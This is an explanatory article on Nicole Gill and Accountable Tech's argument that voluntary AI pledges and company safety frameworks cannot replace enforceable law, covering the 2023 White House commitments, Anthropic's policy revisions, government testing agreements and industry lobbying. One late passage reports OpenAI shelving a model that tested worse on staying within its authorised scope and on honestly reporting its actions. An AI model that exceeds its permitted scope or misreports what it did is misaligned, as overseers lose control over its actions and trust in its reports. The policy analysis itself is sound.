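# Nicole Gill and Accountable Tech on industry self-regulation and voluntary AI commitments

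## Gill, Accountable Tech and the 2023 White House commitments

Nicole Gill is a US political campaigner who co-founded Accountable Tech and led it as executive director. The non-profit pressed for tighter regulation of large technology companies from May 2020 until it closed in August 2025. From 2023, Gill and her colleagues also worked on artificial intelligence, arguing that promises by AI companies cannot replace enforceable law. The first promises they addressed were voluntary commitments that seven companies made at the White House on 21 July 2023. Gill issued a statement on them the same day, and in August the group published an alternative, the Zero Trust AI Governance framework, with the AI Now Institute and the Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC).

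Gill worked in progressive politics before she moved into technology policy. Her biography in Accountable Tech's *About Our Leadership* lists national campaigns on marriage equality, progressive tax reform and the defence of the Affordable Care Act, the 2010 health insurance law. Her experience was in building coalitions to win votes and court cases, and the group took a similar approach to AI, issuing public statements, coalition letters and policy papers and supporting particular bills.

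### Accountable Tech before AI

Gill started the group with Jesse Lehrich, a former foreign affairs spokesman for Hillary Clinton's 2016 presidential campaign. A news report of the launch, reposted in Accountable Tech's *Twitter becomes Trump’s latest enemy after it tags his claims as false* (2020), called Gill "another liberal activist" and said the group aimed to press technology companies to fight misinformation. The Washington Times (2020), a conservative newspaper, portrayed the group as an attempt to enlist Facebook and Twitter in unseating Donald Trump. Despite this partisan origin, some of what the group later supported drew votes from both parties, including the children's privacy law it campaigned for in California in 2022, which passed unanimously.

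On 30 July 2020 Trump suggested in a post that that year's election might be delayed. Lehrich responded in Accountable Tech's *Facebook and Twitter Must Act on Election Disinformation* (2020) that the platforms' rules on election falsehoods were far too weak. By September the group wanted the companies to certify "Platform Poll Watchers" to police content, and to switch off the algorithms behind trending topics for the last weeks of the campaign. The platforms did introduce temporary measures, including click-through prompts, limits on sharing and stronger warning labels. *About Our Impact*, Accountable Tech's timeline of its campaigns, attributes these to public pressure and counts many of them among the group's own proposals. Many others were also pressing the companies, so Accountable Tech's share of the credit is hard to establish.

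In March 2021, Accountable Tech and the American Economic Liberties Project, an anti-monopoly group, began a larger campaign. They assembled more than three dozen organisations, including EPIC, to demand a ban on what they called surveillance advertising. Their press release, which Common Dreams published as *Dozens of Advocacy Groups Launch Coalition to Ban Surveillance Advertising* (2021), defined the term as extensively tracking and profiling people, then targeting them with advertisements based on their past behaviour, relationships and identity.

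The coalition traced the harm to how Facebook and Google make their money, which is by selling advertisements. The longer they hold a person's attention, the more advertisements they can show and the more data they can gather to target later ones. So they also use their profiles of users to select news feeds and recommendations, and the feeds fill with extreme or false material because people engage with it. On this account, better moderation can only treat a symptom, since the companies earn money from the material their moderators are supposed to suppress. The weakest step in the argument is the link between profiling and extreme content, because a platform that sold untargeted advertisements would still profit from attention. A ban on profiling might therefore do a great deal for privacy but less to reduce extreme content.

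The campaigners wanted a legal ban on surveillance advertising. In September 2021 Accountable Tech filed a 65-page petition asking the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the US agency for consumer protection and competition, to prohibit the practice as an unfair method of competition. In January 2022 Senator Cory Booker and Representatives Anna Eshoo and Jan Schakowsky introduced a bill to ban it. In August 2022 the FTC announced that it was exploring rules on commercial surveillance and, by Accountable Tech's account, cited the petition. Neither the petition nor the bill had produced a ban by the time Accountable Tech closed.

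Two smaller projects are more directly relevant to AI because each tested a company's public promise. After the Supreme Court moved to overturn Roe v. Wade, the ruling that had protected abortion rights, Google promised to protect the privacy of people seeking abortions. Accountable Tech ran an experiment and reported that Google was still keeping location data and searches for abortion clinics. In May 2025, Accountable Tech (2025) asked five young people to test Instagram's Teen Accounts, which Meta had presented as safer for young users, and found that the protections did not always match Meta's promises. A test with five people can show that a safeguard fails but not how often, and Accountable Tech was campaigning on these issues as well as running both tests.

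A company can also drop a voluntary measure openly, as Meta did in January 2025 when it announced an end to its fact-checking. Accountable Tech pressed Meta to reverse the decision, but no US law required the company to check facts.

Accountable Tech announced its closure on 14 August 2025 and posted its last thread two weeks later. In an undated letter to supporters, *A message from Accountable Tech*, Gill wrote that the organisation would wind down and put its efforts into its partner Design It For Us. The only reason she gave was that young people had grown up with the harms of large technology companies and would lead any victory over them. Design It For Us began in March 2022 as a campaign that Accountable Tech created with two youth groups, LOG OFF and Tech(nically) Politics, and grew into a coalition under Emma Lembke and Zamaan Qureshi. It describes itself as an advocate of safer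 social media and online platforms for children, teenagers and young adults, a narrower field than Accountable Tech had covered.

Gill's last known dated statement on AI came on 1 July 2025, six weeks before the announcement. In a release from Accountable Tech (2025), she welcomed the Senate's 99–1 vote to strip a ban on state AI laws from a budget bill. She and the group therefore took their positions on AI between July 2023 and that summer.

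### Self-regulation, voluntary commitments and safety frameworks

Under self-regulation, companies write, apply and check the rules for their own products. One example is Facebook's Oversight Board, a panel the company created to review its decisions about what users may post. In June 2020 Accountable Tech, then in its first weeks, called the board a sham, arguing that Facebook did not intend to give it the power to hold the company to account. A weak panel may be better than none, but the company under review had decided how much power the panel would have.

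Voluntary commitments are public promises by companies that carry no legal penalty of their own if broken. The White House commitments of July 2023 are the best-known example in AI. A government can solicit such promises, settle their wording and announce them without gaining any power to enforce them.

In an industry-led safety framework, an AI company sets out its own tests, risk thresholds and safeguards. Anthropic published one, its Responsible Scaling Policy, in September 2023. The policy described levels of dangerous capability and the protections each would require, and the company has rewritten it several times since. Such frameworks tend to be much more specific than a pledge made jointly with competitors, but the company can change the terms on its own. Caio Machado, a Harvard research fellow, said in an interview for CIVICUS's *AI GOVERNANCE* (2026) that where the law requires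 nothing, safeguards depend largely on each company's policies.

The categories overlap. A company may promise a government that it will write a framework, and if nobody outside the company checks the promise or the framework, both amount to self-regulation.

### What the companies promised

Seven companies made voluntary AI commitments to the White House on 21 July 2023: Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. The White House published the full text as *Ensuring Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy AI* (2023), which lists eight commitments under the headings of safety, security and trust.

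The first commitment is red-teaming, which means deliberately attacking a system to find out how it can fail or do harm. The companies agreed to have both their own staff and outsiders do this for every major public release of a model within the pledge's scope. They would give significant attention to whether a model makes it easier to build or obtain biological, chemical or radiological weapons, whether it helps with hacking, what it can do once connected to other tools or physical equipment, whether it can copy itself, and whether it produces bias and discrimination. In its public fact sheet, preserved in AGORA's *Voluntary Commitments from Leading Artificial Intelligence Companies* (2023), the administration described this as testing before release, but the numbered commitment includes no such timing. The nearest equivalent is in the introduction, where the White House wrote that companies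 have a duty to make sure products are safe before introducing them to the public.

The companies also committed to setting up or joining a forum to develop common safety standards and share information about dangerous capabilities and attempts to get round safeguards. They would protect the unreleased weights of their models, the numbers learned in training that are needed to run a copy, by giving access only to staff whose jobs required it and watching for insider threats. They would also offer prizes or bounties to outsiders who found and reported flaws.

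Under trust, the companies promised to develop watermarks or records of origin so people could tell when audio or images came from an AI system. They promised public reports on each significant new model, covering safety evaluations, limitations, the results of adversarial testing, and effects on fairness and bias. The last two commitments were to prioritize research on societal risks, including discrimination and threats to privacy, and to build advanced systems that help with problems such as climate change and early cancer detection.

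An outsider could check some of these promises much more easily than others. Anyone can see whether a company has published a report on a new model, although the company decides which releases are significant and which evaluations it can responsibly disclose. The watermarking commitment has no deadline and covers only systems introduced after a company has developed its watermark, so a company that was slow to develop one would have little to mark. The companies committed "generally" to empowering safety teams, protecting children and advancing privacy, and it is difficult to imagine what evidence would show that a company had broken that promise.

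The commitments were also narrow in scope. Where they mention particular models, they apply only to models more powerful overall than the industry frontier of the time, and the White House named GPT-4, Claude 2, PaLM 2, Titan and the image generator DALL-E 2 as examples of models at or behind that frontier. Those provisions therefore covered nothing that the public could use in July 2023. The wording does not specify whether the frontier stays fixed at that date or moves with each new release. If it stays fixed, ordinary progress would bring most later flagship models within the pledge, but if it moves, only a model that overtakes everything else on the market would count.

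On 12 September the White House announced a second group of signers: Adobe, Cohere, IBM, Nvidia, Palantir, Salesforce, Scale AI and Stability. Their version, the White House's *Voluntary AI Commitments* (2023), covers any model more powerful than the signer's own most advanced one. Under the July wording, a company some way behind the leaders might have released models for years without triggering the pledge. But the September text also has qualifications that were not in the version for the first seven companies. The new signers would attend to the listed dangers only "where relevant to the model's capabilities and use case", and their testing and information sharing had to be consistent with privacy laws, regulations and contractual obligations. A sentence added to the preamble makes the management of each commitment specific to each system's capabilities.

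In both texts, the companies intended the commitments to last only until regulations covering substantially the same issues came into force, and neither text includes a review date in case no such regulations arrived. In July the administration called the commitments "only a first step" towards binding obligations and wrote that new laws, oversight and enforcement would be necessary. In September it called them a bridge to government action. The White House and critics of the pledge therefore agreed that legislation was needed. They had more room to disagree about how far anyone should rely on the promises in the meantime.

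Much of that depends on what happens when a company breaks a commitment. On the day of the announcement, O'Brien and Miller (2023) reported in the Associated Press article *White House sets AI safeguard agreements with Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft* that some commitments called for third-party oversight without specifying who would audit the technology or hold the companies accountable. Three days later, EPIC made the same point about accountability in *White House Announces New, Voluntary Commitments from Leading AI Companies* (2023) and called on Congress and federal regulators for enforceable rules. The texts of the commitments name no auditor and include no schedule for reporting to the government, no complaints procedure and no penalty.

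Existing law offered one possible way to enforce the commitments. The law firm Davis Wright Tremaine, in *White House Announces Voluntary AI Governance Commitments from Seven Leading Companies* (2023), also found no enforcement terms, but pointed out that a company that breaks a public promise may be deceiving consumers. Section 5 of the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) Act, which Accountable Tech had invoked against surveillance advertising two years earlier, prohibits unfair and deceptive practices, and the FTC had already treated some broken public promises as violations. A Section 5 case would punish the deception, not the unsafe product. The FTC would have to choose to bring it, and would need a promise definite enough to break. It might have a case against a company that released a major new model without publishing a report on it, but probably not against one that had merely failed to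 "work toward" sharing information.

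## Why they held that voluntary pledges cannot replace law

On the day the companies made their White House commitments, Gill applauded the Biden administration in Accountable Tech's *Statement on Big Tech Companies’ Commitment to Voluntary AI Safeguards* (2023) and called independent security testing, watermarks, public reporting and more research on risk "important first steps". But she wrote that voluntary safeguards were "no substitute for comprehensive executive and legislative action", and that technology companies should have to prove their products safe before releasing them. With the 2024 elections approaching, she wanted the administration to enforce the statutes against voter suppression and foreign interference, and to clarify that existing election rules prohibited deceptive AI campaign advertisements.

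Two weeks earlier, her organisation had itself asked for pledges. In a comment of 7 July to the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy, Accountable Tech (2023) urged the administration to push industry leaders to commit to publishing datasheets on the data behind a model, publishing model cards on its intended uses, caveats and safeguards, and watermarking AI-generated video, images and audio. Developers would also assess systemic risks before release and report on them publicly, then publish annual impact assessments with independent audits after release. The pledges the White House then obtained included watermarking and public reports, but not independent audits. Accountable Tech therefore objected to relying on pledges in place of law, not to pledges as such, and most of its comment was about enforcement, executive action and bills already before Congress.

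### The argument and the main objections

Accountable Tech made this argument in parts, across Gill's statement, the July comment and the framework it published with AI Now and EPIC in August 2023. The argument has four premises: that self-regulation failed with social media, that competition rewards early release, that breaking a pledge carries no penalty, and that AI is already causing harm, so delay allows more of it.

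Accountable Tech wrote that the rise of the technology giants showed "the failure of self-regulation", as policymakers stood by for years. Gill wrote that large technology companies had a history of saying one thing and doing another. Linda Griffin, a vice president at Mozilla, which makes the Firefox browser, similarly wrote that summer in *How to Avoid Repeating the Self-Regulatory Fallacy with AI* (2023) that private companies had spent decades ignoring rules they had written for themselves.

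The social media precedent is a good reason for suspicion, but it cannot prove that AI companies will behave in the same way. Social media platforms wrote most of their content rules alone, whereas the AI companies made their promises to a government that published the wording. The history also shows only what happened without a law, and a law written in 2010 might have worked badly too. Hemphill and Longstreet report in *How Private Governance Mitigates AI Risk* that some academics who study self-regulation are more hopeful about combining industry rules with government oversight. Gill could accept that finding, since the July commitments lacked such oversight.

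The premise about competition is clearest in Accountable Tech's joint *Zero Trust AI Governance Framework* (2023), which describes a "toxic arms race" in which companies rush unsafe systems to market to keep the advantage of being first. The three groups added that companies had cut AI ethics teams, ignored internal alarms and become less transparent as the race intensified. If one company spends three months on testing and its rival skips them, the careful company may lose customers. Unlike a promise, a law that binds both companies removes the rival's advantage.

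But unsafe products also cost companies money. A bank or hospital will drop a supplier whose chatbot invents facts, and a public failure can damage a brand for years. That pressure works best when the customer is harmed. It does much less to protect a voter who hears a fake recording of a candidate, or a job applicant whom an automated system wrongly rejects, because neither bought the product.

Gill did not spell out the point about penalties in her statement. The joint framework comes close to it, since the groups refused to rely on "the good will of companies". Griffin wrote more directly that without enforceable penalties or a watchdog, the promise of AI safety was only a handshake agreement. If a company breaks a pledge, the FTC might still bring a deception case, journalists might notice, and Congress might respond with something harsher. Even so, Hemphill and Longstreet, who favour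 private governance, conceded that soft law (rules and promises that nobody can directly enforce) lacks effective enforcement and has to rely on incentives. Reputation is an incentive only if outsiders can discover the breach, and they could not do so for several of the White House commitments.

The last premise was a reply to companies that wanted regulation to wait. In its comment, Accountable Tech quoted Microsoft's chief economist, Michael Schwarz, who had argued against regulating AI before it caused meaningful harm and noted that driver's licences became compulsory only after dozens of people had died in car accidents. It also quoted Kent Walker, Google's president of global affairs, who saw merit in being "a little incremental". Accountable Tech answered that the harm had already started. On the night before a vote in Chicago, a Twitter account posing as a news outlet had posted a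 faked video of a mayoral candidate. Ron DeSantis's presidential campaign had shared AI-generated images of Donald Trump hugging Anthony Fauci. A fake picture of an explosion at the Pentagon had briefly unsettled financial markets. These incidents showed people were already using the tools to deceive, although Accountable Tech offered no evidence that any of them had changed a vote.

Urgency can also be an argument for pledges, because companies can sign one within weeks and Congress may take years to pass a law. Accountable Tech's answer was to start with existing civil rights, consumer protection and competition laws, which already applied to AI, so agencies could act without waiting for a new statute. This is a good answer for discrimination and fraud, but a weaker one for the dangers that took up much of the first White House commitment, such as a model that helps someone build a biological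 weapon, because no federal statute at the time required developers to test for them.

### Why company-run audits were not enough

The three groups behind the Accountable Tech framework expected any regime to fail if it depended on voluntary compliance or handed key parts of the process to industry. They included complex frameworks that rely mainly on audits, especially first-party audits, which a company carries out itself, and second-party audits, which it contracts out to vendors. Such schemes might be strong on paper, they wrote, but in practice tended to strengthen the industry's leaders, overburden small businesses and make it harder for regulators to enforce the law.

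The groups gave little explanation of how this happens, but it is not hard to work out. A company that chooses the auditor, frames the questions and controls access to the system can influence the result without anybody lying. A large company can also afford an elaborate audit more easily than a small one. A regulator who suspects a problem may first have to explain why a favourable audit was wrong. Much of the outside red-teaming that companies promised the White House would count as second-party work under the groups' definitions, because the companies would hire the testers.

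The groups still wanted audits after a product's release. They proposed annual assessments of its effects on civil rights and privacy. Independent third parties would have full access to the system and its data, and the results would be published. The groups did not specify who would choose or pay these auditors. Payment may matter less than they implied, since companies also pay the auditors of their financial accounts, who have legal duties. Who writes the standard and who can punish a false report may matter more.

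The framework appeared a month before Anthropic's first Responsible Scaling Policy and before most other companies' safety frameworks. Gill is not known to have commented on any of these company policies, so applying her argument to them is an inference, though a fairly safe one because they leave each company in charge of its own rules. Some companies have since added outside checks. In April 2026, for example, Anthropic gave its Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body it describes as external, the power to approve the reviewers of its risk reports (Anthropic, 2026). This puts some distance between the company and its reviewers but does not create a regulator.

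### The election accord and the testing agreements

On 16 February 2024 twenty companies, including Google, Microsoft, Meta, OpenAI, Adobe and TikTok, signed an accord to work towards identifying and labelling deceptive AI-generated election content. Accountable Tech (2024) released Gill's response the same day. She accused the industry of rushing out its technology with little regard for how it could spread disinformation and hate. She wrote that this negligence was already harming communities and democracies, and that people had needed labels on AI content "yesterday".

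Gill complained about early release and delay, not about the accord being voluntary. Google, Microsoft, Meta and OpenAI had promised watermarks or similar tools the previous July, but seven months later there was still no strong common standard. The accord did, however, bring AI developers and social platforms together to work on labelling, a kind of cooperation Accountable Tech had asked the White House to encourage.

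She was friendlier to the agreements that OpenAI and Anthropic made with the US government in August 2024. The agreements would give the US AI Safety Institute, part of the Commerce Department, early access to major new models to evaluate their capabilities and risks, according to Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI, Anthropic Agree to Work With US Institute on Safety* (2024). The institute planned to suggest safety improvements before and after release. Zawya's *OpenAI and Anthropic to share AI models with US government* reported that it also wanted its tests to support the companies' existing voluntary commitments.

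Accountable Tech's *OpenAI and Anthropic agree to send models to US government* (2024) includes Gill's comment to VentureBeat that products would be better and safer the more insight regulators gained. VentureBeat also paraphrased her as saying that AI companies had to follow through with their promises. Her warmer tone makes sense, because government specialists would examine a model before the public could use it. That was closer to what she had asked for in July 2023, although the companies had joined by choice.

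These agreements have lasted. In May 2026 Google, Microsoft and xAI signed agreements with the institute's successor, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, according to Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety* (2026). OpenAI and Anthropic renegotiated theirs to fit the Trump administration's priorities. All five major US developers now give the government early access, but participation is still voluntary, according to Tom's Hardware's *Google, Microsoft, and xAI agree to let US government test AI models*. A voluntary scheme can therefore include every leading company in a country, at least when the government wants it and the companies see some benefit.

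### Whether the companies kept their promises

Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, scored all 16 companies that had signed by the end of 2024, including Apple, which joined that July. They divided the eight commitments into 30 indicators, using excerpts from the original wording. A company received one point for each indicator that its own public documents up to 31 December 2024 showed it had met, and none otherwise. Two of the researchers separately scored all 480 company-indicator pairs and agreed on about three-quarters of them, and the whole team settled the rest.

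The average score was 53%. OpenAI came first with 83%, followed by Anthropic with 80% and Google with 77%, while Apple came last with 13%. The seven companies that signed in July 2023 averaged 69%, against 45% for the eight that signed in September. Every company reported what its models could do, which also helps to advertise them. Scores were lowest on protecting model weights, where the average was 17% and 11 companies scored zero. (The paper also gives this average as 22.9%, but that figure is inconsistent with its company scores.) Only OpenAI and Anthropic earned the point for sharing information with the government, both through the testing agreements that Gill had welcomed.

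Watermarking had the highest average, at 92%, but many companies passed because they made no audio or image models and so had nothing to watermark. The eight that did make such models averaged 84%.

A company could score zero in this study without breaking its promise, because only the commitment on public reporting required companies to publish anything, and a company has good reasons not to describe how it protects its model weights. A point could also mean little. Wang and colleagues credited Meta with protecting children because it worked with two child-safety organisations, even though encryption on its platforms prevents the detection of child sexual exploitation. The scores also cannot show whether the pledges changed what companies did. The researchers suspected that the early signers' practices already fitted the commitments better than later signers' did.

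The study supports Gill most strongly on the difficulty of checking whether companies keep their pledges. About 17 months after the first pledges, a determined team of researchers could not tell from public documents whether most signers had protected their model weights. The study gives less support to the idea that companies sign pledges and then ignore them, since each of the six highest scorers had documented at least two-thirds of the indicators.

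Anthropic's safety policy is a better test of what happens when a promise could become expensive to keep. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025) described a public commitment not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm unless the company's safeguards kept the risks below acceptable levels. Anthropic replaced that text on 24 February 2026. The new version, *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), separated the plans the company expected to carry out whatever its rivals did from more ambitious recommendations for the whole industry. Anthropic wrote that "we cannot commit to following them unilaterally", referring to the recommendations.

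Anthropic said it made the change because of a collective action problem. It argued that if one developer paused while the others carried on, the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace, and the one that paused would lose its ability to do safety research. Anthropic said this had not yet happened but seemed likely enough to prepare for.

Critics and defenders disagree about how much Anthropic gave up. In *AI Needs Accountability. We Can’t Rely on Companies and Governments Alone* (Just Security, 2026), a founding member of Meta's Oversight Board accused Anthropic of quietly gutting the policy's central safeguard. But the 2025 version already had a footnote that allowed Anthropic to lower its required safeguards if a rival reached a dangerous capability without equivalent protections. An Anthropic insider defended the change on similar grounds in *Responsible Scaling Policy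 v3*, a personal post on the Effective Altruism Forum, but admitted that readers could easily have thought the old policy was binding. The new version also adds requirements, including a risk report every three to six months. In April Anthropic clarified that it remained free to pause development whenever it thought this appropriate, which is a much weaker promise than a commitment to pause.

Anthropic's reasoning closely resembles the 2023 framework's premise about competition. It suits the company, since it excuses a weaker promise, but Anthropic did not use it to argue against regulation. The company wrote that the best way to implement its recommendations was probably for third parties to govern all the relevant developers, possibly through national regulation, with countries harmonising their rules to avoid a race to the bottom. The need for harmonisation also shows a limit to the case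 for law, because a US statute alone would not restrain a competitor elsewhere.

OpenAI provided a counterexample seven months later. It dropped the planned October release of a new model, GPT-6.1 Astra, after researchers raised safety concerns during internal testing (CNA, *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests*, 2026). Saachi Jain, the company's head of safety, said the model had done worse than its predecessor on two evaluations, which tested whether it stayed within its authorised scope and how it reported the actions it had taken (Kanchwala, *'More Deceptive Than Predecessor'*, 2026). OpenAI confirmed that the model "didn’t quite meet the bar" for safety (Ray, *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'*, 2026).

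OpenAI had intended the model for ChatGPT and for Codex, its coding product, so not releasing it was probably a sacrifice. Competition evidently does not force a company to release everything it builds. But OpenAI had set the standard, run the tests and judged the results itself, and it could have lowered the standard. Gill's argument allows that companies sometimes act responsibly, but she was concerned that the public had no way to require them to.

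### Soft law and the revoked executive order

Daniel Castro and Hodan Omaar of the Center for Data Innovation, a technology policy think tank, took the opposite view on the same day as Gill's statement. They welcomed the commitments because governments and companies can create and refine soft law much faster than legislation, which matters when the technology changes quickly. They wanted the administration to keep adjusting the commitments as risks changed, and to persuade its allies to avoid heavy-handed rules such as the EU's proposed AI Act. Hemphill and Longstreet also argued that soft law crosses borders easily because it isn't tied to one jurisdiction.

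Voluntary pledges are easy to weaken as well as to improve. The White House revised its commitments in less than eight weeks, and the September text was wider in scope but looser in places. Anthropic published eight versions of its policy between September 2023 and May 2026, some stricter than the version before and one without its best-known promise.

Soft law can also prepare the way for legislation. GovAI, a research centre on AI governance, writes in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* that company safety frameworks served as a foundation for California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and the EU's AI Act. Gill welcomed the RAISE Act when it passed the New York State Senate in June 2025. On this view, voluntary frameworks are useful as drafts, because they let legislators see what companies can already do before requiring it of everyone. That is compatible with what Gill wrote in 2023, as long as legislation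 follows.

President Biden's October 2023 executive order on AI was the main binding federal measure that followed the pledges, and President Trump revoked it in January 2025. In Accountable Tech's *Statement on President Trump’s Repeal of White House Order on AI* (2025), Gill wrote that the order's protections would disappear with it. She warned that developers would no longer have to test for or report the cyber and physical security threats their models posed, and she urged Congress to pass comprehensive legislation.

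The voluntary commitments outlived the order, as Wang and colleagues pointed out, because nobody had undone them. This is awkward for Gill's position because she had asked for executive as well as legislative action in July 2023, and Accountable Tech's comment that month had concentrated on what the president could do without Congress. Those measures were quicker to obtain than a statute, but the next president could also cancel them without Congress. The pledges' survival is only weak evidence in their favour, since they had imposed no legal duty that a new administration might want to remove. A statute would have been harder to undo than the order or the pledges, but Congress had passed no comprehensive AI law by the time Accountable Tech closed.

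## Their argument that industry lobbying shapes AI policy

Gill held the technology industry partly responsible for Congress's delay. In a May 2024 statement (Accountable Tech, 2024), she wrote of its "profound and pervasive power to shape the policymaking process". Academics use a narrower term, regulatory capture, for cases where an industry shapes the policy meant to govern it so that it serves the industry over the public. In *How Do AI Companies “Fine-Tune” Policy?*, Wei, Ezell and colleagues count a policy outcome as capture only if it goes against the public interest and resulted from industry influence. Lobbying that fails, or that leads to a policy in the public interest, is therefore not capture.

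Accountable Tech makes three complaints without clearly separating them: companies praise regulation in public while opposing it in private, steer lawmakers towards slow processes, and get privileged access to the people who write the rules. Internal documents can expose private opposition, and a guest list can prove access, but neither shows that lawmakers would have acted differently if the companies had not lobbied.

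### Altman in Washington and Brussels

On 16 May 2023 Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, asked a Senate subcommittee to regulate his industry. According to Axios' *AI leaders* (2023), he wanted independent audits, tests of potentially dangerous models before release, and a new agency to license work above a certain level of capability. Seven weeks later, Accountable Tech itself asked the White House for similar testing and audits.

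Gill distrusted Altman, and within days of the hearing she published an op-ed in Fast Company, listed in Accountable Tech's *POV* (2023), asking whether he was "the new Mark Zuckerberg". She thought members of Congress, who had welcomed him with a bipartisan steak dinner, should have been scrutinising him instead. Accountable Tech's *ChatGPT Could Leave Europe, OpenAI CEO Warns* (2023) quotes a passage accusing lawmakers of being ready to "trust Altman to self-regulate under the guise of ‘innovation’".

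In its July comment to the White House, Accountable Tech cited the op-ed for the point that industry leaders had asked Congress for laws before, while "spending millions to defeat the very legislation they publicly praise". Facebook is a good example. In 2018 Zuckerberg said the company welcomed more regulation, particularly on the transparency of online political advertising. The next day, Quartz's *Facebook’s Quiet Battle to Kill the First Transparency Law* reported that, according to transparency campaigners and congressional staff, Facebook had been working against the Honest Ads Act, which would have required that transparency. Facebook's behaviour was a reason to check what OpenAI was doing, and evidence about OpenAI emerged within weeks.

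On 24 May Altman said in London that OpenAI would try to comply with the EU's AI Act but could "cease operating" in Europe if it found that impossible (Perrigo, 2023, *OpenAI Could Quit Europe Over New AI Rules, CEO Sam Altman Warns*). His main objection was that the draft might classify ChatGPT and GPT-4 as "high risk". He soon withdrew the threat. In June, *OpenAI Lobbied the E.U. to Water Down AI Regulation* (Perrigo, 2023) described documents that Time had obtained from the European Commission through freedom of information requests.

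In September 2022, OpenAI sent EU officials a seven-page white paper arguing that general-purpose systems such as GPT-3 should not count as high risk, a label that brought requirements on transparency, traceability and human oversight. The company asked officials to drop an amendment that would have applied the label to systems whose text or images could pass for human work. It also wanted exemptions for some uses in education and employment, such as drafting job descriptions, and the freedom to make safety updates without a long official assessment first.

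The European Parliament approved a version of the Act in June 2023 without that amendment. This version also dropped wording that suggested general-purpose systems were inherently high risk, and gave the makers of powerful "foundation models" a shorter list of duties. "They got what they asked for," Sarah Chander of the campaign group European Digital Rights told Time. OpenAI replied that it had offered its views at the request of EU policymakers and supported the EU's goal of safe AI.

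These documents are good evidence of lobbying, but they don't quite show that Altman contradicted himself. OpenAI wrote the white paper eight months before the Senate hearing and before it had released ChatGPT. A company can also want strict rules for the most powerful models and still think that a tool for drafting job descriptions doesn't need them. Daniel Leufer of the digital rights group Access Now described a more awkward inconsistency. He said OpenAI boasted to officials about its safety measures but resisted proposals to make them the legal minimum. How much OpenAI changed the Act is also uncertain, because Google and Microsoft had lobbied to loosen it too and lawmakers may have found some of the arguments convincing.

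Altman later changed his position in public. In May 2025 he told senators that the US should keep doing what had worked and "not make a silly mistake", testimony that Fortune (2025) called "worlds away" from his 2023 appearance. Gill's warning against relying on his earlier enthusiasm looks sound in retrospect, although his public change of position doesn't show that he had privately opposed regulation.

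### Calls to go slowly

In a July 2023 comment, Accountable Tech accused industry leaders of trying to look thoughtful while delaying accountability. It said they did this by dwelling on the distant danger that AI could wipe out humanity, calling for a new federal agency, and praising proposals that would cause delay. Google's Kent Walker, for example, had praised bills that began with long periods of information-gathering. The comment also quoted Google and Microsoft executives on the merits of waiting.

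Walker openly said what he wanted, but it is hard to show that he or anyone else in the industry slowed Congress down. Accountable Tech itself says that major privacy and competition bills passed key committees in the previous Congress with overwhelming bipartisan support, and failed only because they never reached a floor vote. Lobbying may be why they never got one, but the group did not trace the connection.

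The accusation is also difficult to disprove. If opposing a law counts as obstruction and asking for a new agency counts as stalling, almost nothing a company could say would count in its favour. A fairer test is what the company does when a particular bill has a chance of passing, and Facebook failed that test over the Honest Ads Act.

*Law Proofing the Future* (2026) draws nearly the opposite lesson about speed, arguing that lawmakers who hurry to protect the public may expose it to capture, because AI changes fast and lawmakers who know they don't understand it seek advice from the companies that do. But slowing down helps only if lawmakers use the time to learn from people outside those companies. In 2023, Sarah West of the AI Now Institute doubted that they were doing so. She said executives were encouraging the idea that AI was too difficult for Congress to grasp, a "convenient narrative"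 that moved responsibility from the public's representatives to the industry.

### The Insight Forums and the Senate roadmap

In the autumn of 2023 Chuck Schumer, then the Senate majority leader, and a bipartisan group of senators held nine closed-door meetings called AI Insight Forums. On 15 May 2024 the group published a roadmap for AI policy that left legislation to the Senate's committees and proposed $32 billion for AI research and development.

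Gill responded the same day, calling the forums "a dream scenario for the tech industry". She said the industry had played an outsized role in writing the roadmap and delaying legislation. She found the roadmap most concrete on the industry's priorities and vague about inequality, elections and AI's demand for energy. AI Now's directors called the forums a "stalling tactic" in a statement collected in *US Senate AI Report Meets Mostly Disappointment, Condemnation* (Miller and Hendrix, 2024). AI Now and other groups also published a "shadow report" to rival the roadmap.

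More than 150 people took part in the forums, including academics and civil society groups, but the industry may still have had more of the senators' time. Evan Greer of the campaign group Fight for the Future said that companies such as Microsoft and Amazon got far more time with them than human rights groups did. One expert whom Wei and colleagues interviewed recalled that Schumer's top aide had become a policy executive at Microsoft, which was then the only company with two representatives at the first forum.

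The number of participants doesn't rebut Gill's complaint, because people can attend a meeting without affecting the outcome. Suresh Venkatasubramanian, a Brown University computer scientist and former White House adviser, said that many participants had stressed the need for research on AI's place in society, but that the roadmap funded narrow technical work instead. On his account, civil society groups took part but had little influence. Likewise, the companies' attendance doesn't prove that they shaped the text.

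The roadmap only partly fits Gill's account. IBM's chief executive praised it, as did Chamber of Progress, a technology industry group that was pleased it didn't call for a single federal AI regulator. But the senators also supported a comprehensive privacy law, which Accountable Tech wanted. Matt Mittelsteadt of the Mercatus Center, a free-market research centre, thought the senators had paid too much attention to "apocalyptic risks" and disliked their ideas for new export controls. Hodan Omaar, who had welcomed the White House commitments a year earlier, approved of the roadmap because it aimed to keep the US ahead in AI, a goal senators could easily have without any company's encouragement.

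It is also unclear whether the forums delayed any laws. On the day the roadmap came out, the Senate Rules Committee considered three bills on AI in elections. Without the forums, Congress might have moved faster, or it might have done as little about AI as it had about privacy.

### What AI policy experts said about capture

Wei and colleagues studied how industry influences AI policy by interviewing people who had observed it firsthand. They held 17 interviews in January and February 2024, after the forums and before the roadmap, with experts from government, universities, think tanks and advocacy groups, mostly in the US. They did not contact anyone then working for a company that develops general-purpose AI models. The interviewer showed each expert a table of possible channels of influence and asked which mattered most in AI policy.

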